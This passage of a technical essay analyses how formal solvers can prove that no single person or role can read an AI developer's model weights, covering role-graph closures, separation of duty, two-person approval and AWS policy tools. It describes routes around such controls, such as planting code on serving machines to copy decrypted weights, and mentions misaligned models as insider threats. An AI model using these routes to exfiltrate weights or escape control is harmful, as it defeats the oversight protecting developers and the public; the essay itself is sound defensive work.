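Rule 2 is crude, but a rule like it is necessary. In Xu and colleagues' example, rule 1 alone would stop at R1, R2 and R3 and miss the administrator's permissions that R3 can give to R1. Rule 2 also treats permission to create a role as permission to change one, because the creator chooses what the new role can do. It treats permission to edit a key policy as permission to change every principal, because the policy could give any of them use of the key.

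For the invented company, the closures are:

| Starting principal | May Trainer assume Server? | Closure | Can it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Yes | Trainer and Server | Yes |
| Trainer | No | Trainer | No |
| KeyAdmin | No | All four roles, with every permission | Possibly |

The second result is a proof, as long as the administrators leave the policies alone. The third needs further investigation.

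### What the closure costs

A company with 200 principals has 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs of principals. For each pair, a solver has to determine whether the first principal may act as the second or change its permissions. One query can cover both, because in either case the second principal is the resource of the request. A few hundred more queries would determine who can edit the policies of important keys and buckets.

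The 39,800 queries would take about two hours in sequence at 0.182 seconds each, the median for Barnett and colleagues' tool. The tool's slowest 1% of queries take at least 0.349 seconds each, and if every query were that slow, the total would be about four hours or somewhat more. The queries don't depend on one another, so 20 computers could finish the two-hour job in about six minutes. Computing the closure from the finished graph adds almost no time.

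After an edit to one role's own policies, the company would have to recheck only the edges into or out of that role. There are at most 398 of these, which would take 72 seconds. A change to a service control policy, however, could affect any edge. In the long run, the speed of each check matters less than the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of principals. With 2,000 principals, the full calculation would take more than eight days if the checks ran one at a time.

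### False alarms

An overestimate produces some false alarms. If an analyst applied it to the bank and ignored the rule against holding both jobs, they would conclude that Andy can make Bob a cashier without Adam's help, but the exact analysis shows that he cannot. A false alarm can also come from a path that combines steps that are never available together, such as one that the policies allow only until March and another only from June.

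The alarm about KeyAdmin arises because rule 2 treats limited control as complete control. KeyAdmin can give itself or Trainer permission to decrypt with K, but it cannot fetch the weight files or act as Trainer. A finer analysis would add only the permissions that KeyAdmin can grant, and would show that KeyAdmin cannot read the weights but can make them readable to Trainer. Ana can act as both, so she could grant the permission as KeyAdmin and then read the weights as Trainer. A rule about people would therefore need a different calculation from a rule about principals.

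False alarms are easier to resolve if the tool supplies the path it found, because an analyst can then replay each step under the exact rules. Not every overestimate provides a path. Ferrara and colleagues note that their earlier method could prove that a policy was safe but could not produce an attack when the proof failed.

### Results from real cloud systems

*Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) studies Google Cloud with a model checker, a program that explores every state a modelled system can enter. Google arranges resources in a hierarchy of organisations, folders and projects, and a role granted at one level also applies to everything below it. In one example, Alice may upload and delete files anywhere in a project, while three colleagues may only upload. The model checker correctly found that the colleagues could not delete files.

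The model has only two states, "Grant" and "Deny", and neither represents an assumed role or an edited policy. The method can therefore check inherited permissions but, despite its name, cannot analyze access reached through a series of steps. The study covers three small examples from Google's documentation and gives no running times.

Amazon analyses real paths at a much larger scale. Before AWS launches a new service, a tool called Security Invariants scans the accounts that will run it and builds a graph of their resources. Zelkova determines which edges exist, for example by checking whether a policy lets one role assume another. A second program then searches the graph for violations of Amazon's security rules, including paths by which a role could increase its own permissions.

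Security Invariants can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. Xu and colleagues give details of 12 reviews, which together covered about 2.7 million resources and produced 3,546 findings. The slowest took just over 12 hours. The engineers who built the services could reject a finding if they showed that it was harmless, and they rejected 7.0%:

| Reason for rejection | Share of all findings |
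|---|---|
| Another safeguard already removed the risk | 5.2% |
| The resource was only for testing | 1.7% |
| The tool was wrong | 0.1% |

These figures suggest that engineers can tolerate the false alarms. However, the figures cover all of the tool's checks, many of which look for simpler problems such as missing encryption or logging, so the false-alarm rate for paths between roles could be higher. Xu and colleagues also don't report how many real problems the tool missed.

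Information can flow along a path even if nobody on it gains a permission. Suppose Server may write to a bucket that Trainer may read. Faulty software running as Server could copy the decrypted weights there. Trainer could then read them without ever acting as Server, and the closure contains no edge for this flow.

*Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) analyses indirect paths between internet-connected devices, such as locks and sensors, that exchange messages through AWS. Its tool, IoT:Poker, uses an SMT solver to check whether the policies let one device send a message that another may receive. If they do, the tool draws an edge from the first device to the second. An ordinary graph search then finds the indirect paths.

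The researchers tested the tool on a model of a two-storey building with 17 devices. It proved that the elevator was isolated from the first floor's door-access system and that only the fire-alarm system could influence it. A third rule, that information from a lock on the first floor must stay within that floor's door-access system, failed because the information could travel through a presence sensor to a light bulb upstairs. The light bulbs' policy depended on a name that each device chose for itself, so a compromised bulb could receive messages meant for another.

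Ceragioli and colleagues built the whole graph from 258 real policies from device manufacturers in less than 64 seconds. A quick test showed that no communication was possible in 90.4% of solver runs, a second quick test found a connection in 7.1%, and only 2.5% needed the full method. The counts imply about 2,600 runs for more than 66,000 ordered pairs, presumably because the tool reuses answers. A company might be able to reduce the computation for its own closure in the same way, since many roles have similar policies. The tool can't yet analyze how a policy change affects the paths, but the researchers plan to add this.

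All of these tools analyse policies that already exist. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, instead studies which properties will hold no matter how administrators later extend a policy. In one example, a conference will appoint Alice, Bob or Carol as chair, and all three have submitted papers. If the rules already prevent each of them from reviewing their own paper as chair, the organisers know before appointing any of them that the chair cannot do so. If Dave later becomes a candidate, they need to check only his case.

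Prohibitions are harder to guarantee in this way. "Trainer cannot decrypt with K" may be true only because no rule yet allows Trainer to do so, and the next rule could. Gheorghiu therefore uses a stronger definition. A policy excludes some access only if every extension that granted it would also make every other statement about access derivable, and so would no longer distinguish permitted from forbidden requests. Gheorghiu proves that a program can check such properties by searching for a proof in a logic programming language, but has not yet built such a program.

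The theory also assumes that administrators add rules but never remove them. On AWS, the closest thing to a lasting prohibition is an explicit deny, which works only as long as nobody untrusted can gain permission to remove it.

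## Stating that no single principal can read the model weights

A solver can check the invariant "no single principal can read the model weights" only after engineers write it as a formula. They could write at least five different formulas from that sentence, and these give different results for the same company.

To compare them, suppose the invented AI developer, as it was before Ben's edit, has another employee, Cleo, who maintains the software on the serving machines. Her role, Deployer, can install new versions of that software but has no permission on the bucket or the key.

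| Name | What it forbids | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal rule | Any principal both fetching the weight files and decrypting with K | No, because Server does both |
| Staff-role rule | Any principal except Server doing both | Yes |
| Person rule | Any person doing both, using all their roles and any series of steps | No, because of Ana and Cleo |
| Approval rule | Any read that two people have not approved | No, because AWS asks for no approval |
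| Editor rule | Any one person changing the policies so that somebody can break the person rule | No, because of Ben, among others |

The company complies with only one of these rules, and that rule gives it the least protection.

### A formula about two requests

AWS decides separately whether a principal may fetch a weight file and whether it may decrypt with K, so the formula has to describe two requests from one principal. Write Allowed(p, a, r, c) for the effective-access formula, with principal p, action a, resource r and conditions c. Then:

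```
CanRead(p)  =   Allowed(p, GetObject, file, c1)  ∧  file matches "weights/*"
             ∧  Allowed(p, Decrypt, key/K, c2)
```

The company complies with the principal rule if no values of p, file, c1 and c2 make this true. The conditions in c1 and c2 may differ, for example in the time of day. Keeping them separate can cause a false alarm if no real download could meet both sets, but it can't cause the check to miss any access.

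An engineer used to checks on single requests might write the formula with one action variable instead:

```
a = "GetObject"  ∧  a = "Decrypt"  ∧  …
```

No action equals both strings, so this formula is unsatisfiable whatever the policies contain. The solver would report that the company complies, even after Ben gave Trainer the key.

With the correct formula, the solver immediately returns Server. Editing a policy can't fix this, because the company also needs the availability invariant that Server may always decrypt with K, and something has to be able to read a model for it to run. Even the strictest proposals allow such access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, lists training, fine-tuning, serving and research into a model's internals as work that needs direct access to the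 weights.

Different hardware might make the principal rule workable. The draft calls for AI chips that receive encrypted data and decrypt it only internally. The computer around the chip could then have permission to fetch the files while only the chip could use the key, so neither would do both. Current chips fall short of this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

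### Making an exception for machines

The staff-role rule exempts the machines that have to read the weights:

```
p ≠ "Server"  ∧  CanRead(p)
```

Before Ben's edit, this formula has no solution. After he lets Trainer decrypt with `key/*`, the solver returns Trainer, so the rule catches his mistake. Listing the exempt machines is better than listing the staff roles, because the rule then covers new roles automatically.

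Cleo can get around the rule without changing a policy. She adds a few lines to the serving software that copy the decrypted weights to a bucket she can read, then installs the new version. Server makes every request, and the policies allow each one. Cleo gets the weights, but the solver's answer remains correct because Deployer still can't fetch or decrypt anything.

The exemption is therefore safe only if no one person controls what runs on the exempt machines. Anyone who can install code on a machine can act as that machine's role, so the company should add an edge from Deployer to Server in the graph of principals. Finding such edges may require checking more than AWS policies, because permission to install code often comes from a code repository or build system with its own access rules.

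The SL5 draft addresses the problem by confining the weights to isolated "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run and interactive coding is prohibited. Cleo's change would have to be tested and signed before it reached the weights, so the protection depends on how well somebody examines the code. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, the AI developer Anthropic reported that most of its staff who use its coding agent let it change code without approving each change, although they often skim or read the result. If Cleo works this way, even she may not know what her new version does.

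### Stedi's proof about its own staff

Stedi, which sells software for storing and processing business data, built a tool to check that no Stedi employee can ever reach a customer's data, a rule much like the staff-role rule. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the system, which translates AWS policies into formulas for Z3 in largely the same way as Zelkova.

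Stedi's staff use only roles, so the checker turns each role into one large policy. It gathers the allow and deny statements from every policy attached to the role and puts them together. It then compares the role's formula, R, with a formula for the sensitive access, F, in two ways:

```
F  ∧  ¬R      no solution: the role may do everything in F
F  ∧  R       no solution: the role may do nothing in F
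```

The checker labels the role "allowed" if only the first formula has no solution, "prohibited" if only the second has none, and "inconclusive" in every other case. An engineer investigates inconclusive results.

In one run, F covered reading and writing files in any bucket. Jeon and colleagues expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones. They found the three, plus an inconclusive role that could read every file but write none. For a company guarding secrets, that role is as dangerous as an allowed one, so only the label "prohibited" should count as a pass.

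The same caution applies to model weights. Suppose F covers fetching every file in `weights/` and decrypting with K. Trainer can fetch the files but can't decrypt with K, so its label is inconclusive. A role that could decrypt with K but fetch only one weight file would get the same label, even though it could read that file. Stedi's labels can therefore help sort roles for inspection, but the company would still need the formula CanRead to tell these two roles apart.

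The second comparison exposes a mistake that a plain safety check would miss. If somebody writes F so that no request can satisfy it, as in the formula with one action variable, every role passes `F ∧ R`. But every role also passes `F ∧ ¬R`, so the checker labels them all inconclusive instead of prohibited.

An employee could also reach customer data in steps, by assuming a role in one of Stedi's accounts, then one in another, and finally one in the customer's account. Stedi doesn't search for these paths, because each must end at a role in the customer's account. Instead, it copies the organisation's policies into each customer's account and checks that no role there except the customer's own can read the data.

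This argument holds only if employees can't assume the customer's own roles. That depends on the roles' trust policies, which are resource-based, while Stedi's checker handles only identity-based policies. The checker also ignores conditions, which is dangerous for deny statements. For example, the weights bucket's old deny statement applied only to fetches from outside the private network. A checker that ignored this condition would treat the statement as denying all fetches and wrongly report that nobody can fetch the weights.

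Jeon and colleagues timed the first comparison on 1,000 randomly generated policies. Half took under 58 milliseconds and 90% took under 265, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds, and they had seen other cases that took a minute or more. Wildcards caused much of the delay because Stedi encodes each one as a regular expression, which is simpler than Zelkova's mixture of methods but slower to solve.

### Counting everything one person can reach

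The person rule starts from people instead of principals. Let Roles(h) be all the principals that person h can act as, and let Reach(h) be every permission that h can eventually use by starting from those roles. The rule forbids any person for whom this is true:

```
fetch ∈ Reach(h)  ∧  decrypt with K ∈ Reach(h)
```

The order of the calculation matters. An analyst who examined KeyAdmin and Trainer separately would clear both, and would miss what Ana can do by combining them. The analyst has to pool each person's roles first and then work out what the pool can reach:

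| Person | Roles | Permissions now | What the person can reach | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Trainer, KeyAdmin | Fetch | Both, by rewriting K's key policy | Yes |
| Ben | PolicyAdmin | Neither | Neither | No |
| Cleo | Deployer | Neither | Both, by installing code on Server | Yes |

Ben can't read the weights by himself. He can give any other role permission to read them, but he can't act as any of those roles, so he can only give access to somebody else. The closure method would wrongly flag Ben, because it assumes that anybody who can change a role's permissions gains all of them. Ben's result also depends on having a complete list of his roles. If he runs a nightly script under its own role, he can give that role both permissions and have the script read the weights for him.

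The company has to assemble this list from its staff directory, role assignments and records of who runs which programs, because no access policy contains it. If an entry is missing, the check can pass even though the policy violates the invariant. The company also has to decide how to count AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat. If an agent can use Ana's roles, it has at least her access. If one faulty model runs as several agents, the company should probably combine their roles as it would for one person.

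### The k-person condition

The person rule is a case of separation of duty, the principle that a sensitive task should need at least two different people. Banks and armies applied it, sometimes as the "two-man rule", long before computers. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, give it an exact definition. Suppose a task needs n permissions, q1 to qn, and the organisation wants at least k people to take part. The policies are safe if no k − 1 users hold all the permissions between them:

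```
for all users u1, …, u(k−1):
    perms(u1) ∪ … ∪ perms(u(k−1))   does not contain   {q1, …, qn}
```

Their example is a company that buys goods in four steps: ordering, recording the invoice, checking the delivery, and authorising payment. The company requires that at least three people be involved and that the same person never both order goods and authorise payment. Alice can check deliveries and authorise payments. Bob can order goods and record invoices. Neither can both order and authorise payment, so that requirement holds. But Alice and Bob together can complete all four steps, so the three-person requirement fails.

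Li and colleagues prove that checking the condition is coNP-complete. Given a group of users who violate the condition, a program can quickly confirm the violation, but no known method can quickly show in every case that no such group exists. The proof uses set covering, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some B of the given sets together contain every item on a list. Each item becomes a permission, and each set becomes a user with those permissions. Then B sets cover the list if and only if B users together hold all the permissions, so a fast test of the condition for k = B + 1 would also solve set covering quickly.

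The difficulty comes from the number of groups. For a company with 1,000 employees, a three-person rule means checking 499,500 pairs, and a six-person rule means checking about 8 trillion groups of five. A two-person rule, however, has k − 1 = 1, so each "group" is a single employee:

```
for every user u:   perms(u)  does not contain  {fetch, decrypt with K}
```

A program only has to list each person's permissions and see whether both are there. With 1,000 employees, that takes 1,000 short checks.

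The definition assumes that having one permission never implies having another. Permission to rewrite K's key policy breaks this assumption because it can lead to permission to decrypt. The company should therefore replace perms(u) with Reach(u), which turns the condition into the person rule. For larger k, it would also have to calculate what each group can reach together, since Ben can grant a permission that only Ana can use.

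Many organisations enforce separation of duty indirectly, by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive. The AI developer could forbid anyone from being both Trainer and KeyAdmin, which would stop Ana from reading the weights. It is easy to check that everyone obeys such constraints, but harder to check that the constraints enforce separation of duty. Li and colleagues prove that the second check is coNP-complete, even if each constraint names just two roles and the aim is a two-person rule. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that, in a newer model of access control, realistic examples of mutual exclusion push their safety-checking algorithm close to its worst case.

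A rule that makes two roles mutually exclusive can also stop working when a role's permissions change. After Ben gives the Trainer role the key, nobody holds two exclusive roles, yet anyone who can act as Trainer can read the weights. Letting people hold both roles but use only one at a time doesn't help either because, as Li and colleagues point out, a user can do half the task in one session and finish it in the next.

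A person can also combine permissions held at different times. In another of their examples, Bob orders some goods, loses permission to order, and then gains permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. The same could happen with the weights if the company encrypted the files itself before uploading them. Ana could download the encrypted files as Trainer, move to another team, and receive access to the key months later. The person rule would hold throughout. To prevent this, the company would need to record everyone who has ever been able to fetch the files and deny them the key.

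### Approval by two people

The approval rule applies to each read. Even if Ana has every permission she needs, she must still get a colleague's approval before she downloads a weight file.

A solver can't check this from the policies as they stand, because nothing in the request context records whether a colleague agreed. Somebody has to add that fact. Suppose an approval service put two new condition keys into the context, `requester` and `approver`, each naming a person. The company could then look for a solution to:

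```
Allowed(p, Decrypt, key/K, c)  ∧  ¬(approverExists ∧ approver ≠ requester)
```

If no permitted decryption request lacks an approver or lists the requester as approver, every permitted decryption names a second person. The test for approverExists is needed because a deny statement that only blocked requests whose approver equals the requester would let through a request with no approver, since the condition is false when the key is missing.

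The proof treats the approver's name only as a string. The company has to trust the approval service to identify people correctly, tie each approval to one request, and reject reused approvals. If one administrator can make the service record any name as the approver, that administrator can read the weights without anyone else's approval, and the formula will still have no solution.

AWS's Multi-party approval service, which launched together with its backup service (AWS, 2025), doesn't supply such a key. A customer appoints a team of approvers and sets how many of them must agree. When someone attempts a protected operation, AWS holds the request for up to 24 hours. If enough approvers agree, AWS carries out the operation with the requester's own permissions. Silence counts as a refusal, so a team whose members have left the company would block every protected operation. Since March 2026,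 administrators have been able to hold test votes to check whether approvers still respond (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026).

Customers can't choose which operations AWS's multi-party approval service protects. The guide *Multi-party approval* (AWS, December 2025) lists four, all for backups. In April 2026, AWS (2026) added the import of root certificates, which determine whose digital signatures a payment system trusts. Neither the guide nor the announcement of that addition mentions fetching a file or decrypting with a key. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Multi-party approval* describes two condition keys specific to the service, one for the operation awaiting approval and one for the account that owns the resource. A policy can use these condition keys to control who may start, view or cancel a vote, but not to test whether a vote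 approved a particular read.

Whether one person can cast every vote depends on how the service runs voting. In February 2026, AWS began requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code from an email before voting (AWS, 2026). This was meant to stop administrators of a company's sign-in system from resetting approvers' credentials and voting in their place. Before the change, an administrator might have been able to cast every vote alone. Now the administrator would also need access to the approvers' email, which the same person manages in some companies.

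The AI developer could build its own version from ordinary permissions. It would create a role called WeightReader and a program called Broker, which lets an employee use WeightReader for an hour after a colleague agrees. The solver could then check two facts:

```
p ≠ "Server"  ∧  p ≠ "WeightReader"  ∧  CanRead(p)
p ≠ "Broker"  ∧  Allowed(p, AssumeRole, WeightReader, c)
```

If neither formula has a solution, only Broker can obtain WeightReader directly. But Broker can reach the weights by itself, so anyone who can install code on Broker without another person's help breaks the person rule, just as Cleo does through Server.

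The SL5 draft permits approval workflows like these and also suggests cryptographic split knowledge, in which two people each hold part of a secret and neither part is useful without the other. If a key is split this way, no policy edit could let either person decrypt alone. But the parts have to be combined on some machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy the complete key.

Approving each read does not suit the serving machines, which may need to load the weights at any hour. For them, the company would have to approve each version of their software instead. A company may also approve a period of access, so that one approval can cover many reads.

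### Whether one person can change the rules

Ben complies with the person rule, but he can make edits that let other people break it. They don't have to conspire with him, because a dishonest colleague could exploit a careless edit. The editor rule forbids this by requiring that the person rule still hold after any change one person can make alone.

Ben could write endless different policies, but the solver doesn't have to consider them all. The worst thing he can do to a policy is to make it allow everything. The company can therefore run one test for each person:

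```
for every person h:
    replace each policy that h can edit with   allow  *  *
    check the person rule on the result
```

Ben fails the test. Suppose the company responds with the service control policy that reserves K for Server, which Ben can't edit. Trainer can then no longer decrypt with K, whatever Ben allows. But Ben could still give Trainer permission to start a new machine and pass the Server role to it, and Ana could then run her own code on that machine. The company would have to deny this as well, and repeat the test until it found no more failures.

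The editor rule also justifies an alarm about `key/*`, Ben's original mistake. The alarm would otherwise look false because the service control policy blocks the access, but after Ben's edit, anyone who can change that policy could, acting alone, expose the weights.

The people who maintain the invariants must not be able to weaken them unnoticed. AWS applies a similar principle to its approval teams. Once a team is active, an administrator can't replace its members or lower the number of required votes without the team's approval.

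### What developers and standards require

Published requirements for protecting weights combine parts of several of these rules. The research institute RAND advises developers to encrypt the weights, limit access to authorised people, and restrict it further by role and privilege. This advice is closest to the staff-role rule. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* also introduced the scale of security levels from which the SL5 draft takes its name. Level 5, the highest, is meant to withstand the most important operations of the world's most capable states.

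The SL5 draft goes further and includes a form of the approval rule. Its dual-authorisation control requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations, and for operations on the weights at least one of them must hold the highest of five staff clearances. Thiergart and colleagues give the practical reason that private companies can't vet their employees well enough to rely on any one of them against a sophisticated adversary. The draft also requires two people to be present at all times in the rooms that house the systems. It lets each organisation decide which operations need dual authorisation, so a developer would have to settle that before writing a formula.

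This first draft describes security that its backers hope to make possible by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. In May 2026, after the draft appeared, Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it was sceptical that one of the draft's main ideas, a network with no outside connections, would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic instead set a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

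In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove standing access to its model weights by requiring approval from several people and code review. Employees would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive temporary access with the fewest permissions possible. The sabotage report of February 2026 lists such a control as in use, with a second employee required to approve requests for access to the weights. The report describes approval of access, not of each read. Another control, like the condition on the invented company's bucket, rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks.

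According to the same report, Anthropic's security standard for its most powerful models at the time, ASL-3, does not cover "sophisticated insiders". These are insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Ana and Cleo would both qualify. Until Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, it applied only to highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The second approval therefore serves mainly to stop an attacker who has compromised one employee's account, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop a determined employee with access of their own.

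Anthropic's report does not mention any proof that its policies enforce the second approval, and the dual-authorisation control in the SL5 draft doesn't require one. The published checks of this kind, at Amazon and Stedi, concern customers' data. Anthropic may do more than it has disclosed, because it redacted part of its description of this control for public safety.

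## Who writes the invariants and how they are found

The sentence about the weights has at least five readings, and every possible policy would have satisfied one careless formula for it. Computer scientists call this the specification problem. A solver proves only the statement it is given, and it can't check whether the organisation needed a different one.

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, explains that to get a useful answer from Zelkova, a customer must work out which criteria matter, express them in its query language, and interpret the result. Some advanced AWS customers do all of this, but most people who write access policies have no training in logic.

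### Should users write rules at all?

AWS decided that ordinary users should not write invariants. Writing one takes a lot of work, and checking it gives only a yes or no answer. A "yes" doesn't show whether the user chose the right invariant or wrote it correctly. The work also tends to fall on one security engineer, who has to write invariants for policies that many developers keep changing.

AWS therefore reversed the roles. A program lists the access that a policy grants, and the engineer says whether each item should be there, so the engineer only has to recognise mistakes rather than predict them.

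This still relies on a rule, which AWS wrote on its customers' behalf. The rule is that access from outside the customer's zone of trust may be unsafe. AWS engineers took a couple of years to arrive at it. It suits almost every customer because almost every organisation wants to know which outsiders can reach its data.

No such rule exists for insiders. Suppose a program reports that Trainer may decrypt with K. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know that K protects the weights, that Trainer can also fetch them, and that training jobs don't need them. AWS can't learn all this from the policies, and even inside a company, few people may know it. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that most companies keep their rules in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in unrecorded exceptions. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, says that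 security, legal, communications and finance staff all have to agree on the rules first.

AWS Config supplies ready-made Zelkova checks in which AWS writes the logic and the customer fills in the names. A similar template could work for the model weights if it had blanks for the bucket, the key and the exempt machines. Somebody at the company would still have to fill them in correctly and remember to update them when the next model arrived.

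### Summarising a policy as a list of who has access

AWS produces its lists using stratified abstraction, which generates findings that each describe a group of requests, such as "anybody on network vpc-a". The findings must be sound, meaning that every request the policy allows belongs to at least one of them, so a reviewer who accepts every finding has accepted everything the policy allows. They must also be few enough for a person to read, and specific, since "Everybody has access" would be a sound summary of any policy.

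The program can't build the list by trying every request. There are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses. Backes and colleagues avoid this by grouping requests that the policy treats alike. Their example is a policy with three statements:

```
allow   network is vpc-a or vpc-b
allow   organisation is o-2
deny    network is vpc-b and organisation is not o-1
```

The program first collects the values that the policy mentions. It treats all other networks as one group, and all other organisations as another. That leaves nine combinations to check:

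| | o-1 | o-2 | Other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| vpc-b | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Other network | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

It could report the five allowed combinations as five findings, but the top row amounts to one fact, that anyone on vpc-a has access. Checking every combination also becomes slow as policies grow, since six fields with five values each give 15,625 combinations.

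Stratified abstraction starts from the broadest finding, "anybody", and narrows it only where necessary. For each candidate, Zelkova checks whether the policy allows some request that the candidate covers but no narrower candidate does. For "anybody", the formula is:

```
⟦policy⟧  ∧  network ≠ "vpc-a"       ∧  network ≠ "vpc-b"
          ∧  organisation ≠ "o-1"    ∧  organisation ≠ "o-2"
```

If the formula has a solution, the program keeps the candidate as a finding. Otherwise it replaces the candidate with the narrower ones. The replacement loses nothing, because the solver has just proved that they cover every allowed request. The whole search takes six queries:

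| Candidate | Requests that no narrower candidate covers | Does the policy allow any? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anybody | Other network, other organisation | No | Narrow |
| vpc-a | vpc-a, other organisation | Yes | Keep |
| vpc-b | vpc-b, other organisation | No | Narrow |
| o-1 | Other network, o-1 | No | Narrow |
| o-2 | Other network, o-2 | Yes | Keep |
| vpc-b and o-1 | vpc-b, o-1 | Yes | Keep |

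The program skips the remaining combinations, such as vpc-a with o-1, because a finding it kept already covers them. The reviewer sees three findings: anyone on vpc-a, anyone from o-2, and requests from o-1 on vpc-b. The finding for o-2 is slightly too broad, since the policy denies o-2's requests from vpc-b. An exact finding would need an exception, but the designers preferred short positive statements that people can judge quickly.

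IAM Access Analyzer has used this method since its launch in December 2019. Customers archive the findings that describe intended access. For any other finding, the service links to the policy that grants the access and marks the finding as resolved once an edit removes it. The service repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes. The archived findings come to serve as a rule that customers didn't have to write, because any new finding is access they haven't approved.

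The same method would work on the weights bucket. Its original policy would produce two findings, "Trainer on vpc-lab" and "Server on vpc-lab". If somebody deleted the deny statement, these would become "Trainer" and "Server", with no network. A reviewer could notice the missing restriction without having written a rule about networks.

Backes and colleagues evaluated the method on policies that customers were using. They drew 1,387 at random and discarded those with fewer than ten possible findings, which left 165. Most policies are evidently simple enough to read without help. The remaining 165 ranged from 56 to 810 lines, with a median of 91.

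| Measure | Result on the 165 policies |
|---|---|
| Time per finding | Under 0.43 seconds, except for one policy at 2.27 seconds |
| Findings at most half the number possible | 85% of policies |
| Findings at most a fifth of the number possible | 64% of policies |
| Median share of possible findings that the program had to check | 22% |
| Program had to check every possible finding | 15% of policies |

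The method is clearly fast enough. The percentages are less useful for judging the reviewer's workload, because a fifth of 1,000 possible findings is still 200 to read. The evaluation measured only the program, so it doesn't show how often people archive a finding they should have questioned, even though the whole approach depends on that judgement.

### What counts as public

AWS can write the rule "This bucket must not be public" for all its customers. The rule seems obvious, but it was not easy to define.

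The definition of a public policy has to concern the requests the policy allows, not whether its text allows the principal `*`. A policy that allows everyone except one account is open to almost anyone, yet it doesn't contain that line. A policy that does allow `*` may be harmless if a condition limits access to the company's private network.

A policy is public if it allows a request that comes from none of the accounts or networks its owner has named as trusted. A solver can check this by looking for such a request. Calling a policy public whenever an outsider has access would be too strict, since many companies share a bucket with a partner.

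The names then have to be specific. A condition that accepts any network matching `vpc-*` accepts every private network on AWS, including those of strangers, so a value with a wildcard like this one can't count as a trusted entity.

Network addresses cause more trouble, because a range can be narrow or enormous. The range 11.22.33.0/24 contains 256 addresses and might belong to one office, while 0.0.0.0/0 contains every IPv4 address. A rule against 0.0.0.0/0 alone is easy to defeat by accident or on purpose:

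```
allow   address in 0.0.0.0/1
allow   address in 128.0.0.0/1
```

Each line covers half of all addresses, so together they admit everybody. Limiting the size of each range doesn't help either. With a limit of /8, for example, a policy can list 256 ranges that together cover every address. The definition has to depend on the total number of addresses allowed, after subtracting those the deny statements block, so AWS needed the counting method of D'Antoni and colleagues.

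The method can prove that a policy admits 50 million addresses, but it cannot determine whether that is too many. A bucket open to 16 million strangers' addresses would still pass under AWS's limit. That may be a sensible compromise for a rule that covers every AWS customer, but an AI developer would want a much stricter rule for its model weights.

### Drafting rules with language models

A language model can translate a rule from English into a policy language, which would let people who know the organisation write its rules without learning logic. AWS has built this into Policy in AgentCore, a product for controlling AI agents. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for example to refund a customer. The product checks each call before the tool receives it. AWS released a preview in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview),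 Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made the product generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

Staff describe a rule in English, and the product converts it to Cedar. AWS says that people can read Cedar and automated reasoning tools can analyse it. It also says that the approach works at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. The product refuses every call that no policy permits. A draft has no effect until somebody turns it into a policy, and according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the system deletes drafts after seven days.

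Cedar evaluates each call separately, so it can't express a rule such as "get approval before acting". In mid-2026, AWS released Dogwood, a separate language that accepts every Cedar policy and also allows rules about what an agent did earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's automated reasoning tools don't support rules about earlier actions, so a policy set that uses them can no longer be formally analysed.

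AWS then extended its drafting tool to Dogwood. The tool receives a document of rules and a list of the agent's tools, with the information each tool accepts and returns. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four steps:

1. The tool splits the document into single rules, since one sentence often contains several.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express.
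3. It translates the rest, using the names on the list of tools.
4. A compiler checks that each policy is well formed and that every name in it exists. If not, the tool translates the rule again with the error messages in view, up to a fixed number of times.

The second step guards against a translation that passes the compiler and enforces the wrong thing. In AWS's bank example, the tool would set aside "always act in the customer's best financial interest" because it describes no particular action. It would also set aside a daily limit on a customer's transfers across several sessions, because Dogwood's history covers only one session. A monthly limit on how much of the weights one employee's agents may copy would presumably fail for the same reason.

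AWS gives no figures for how often the resulting policies match what the document's author meant. It tells customers to read each policy beside the sentence it came from.

### Greenlight

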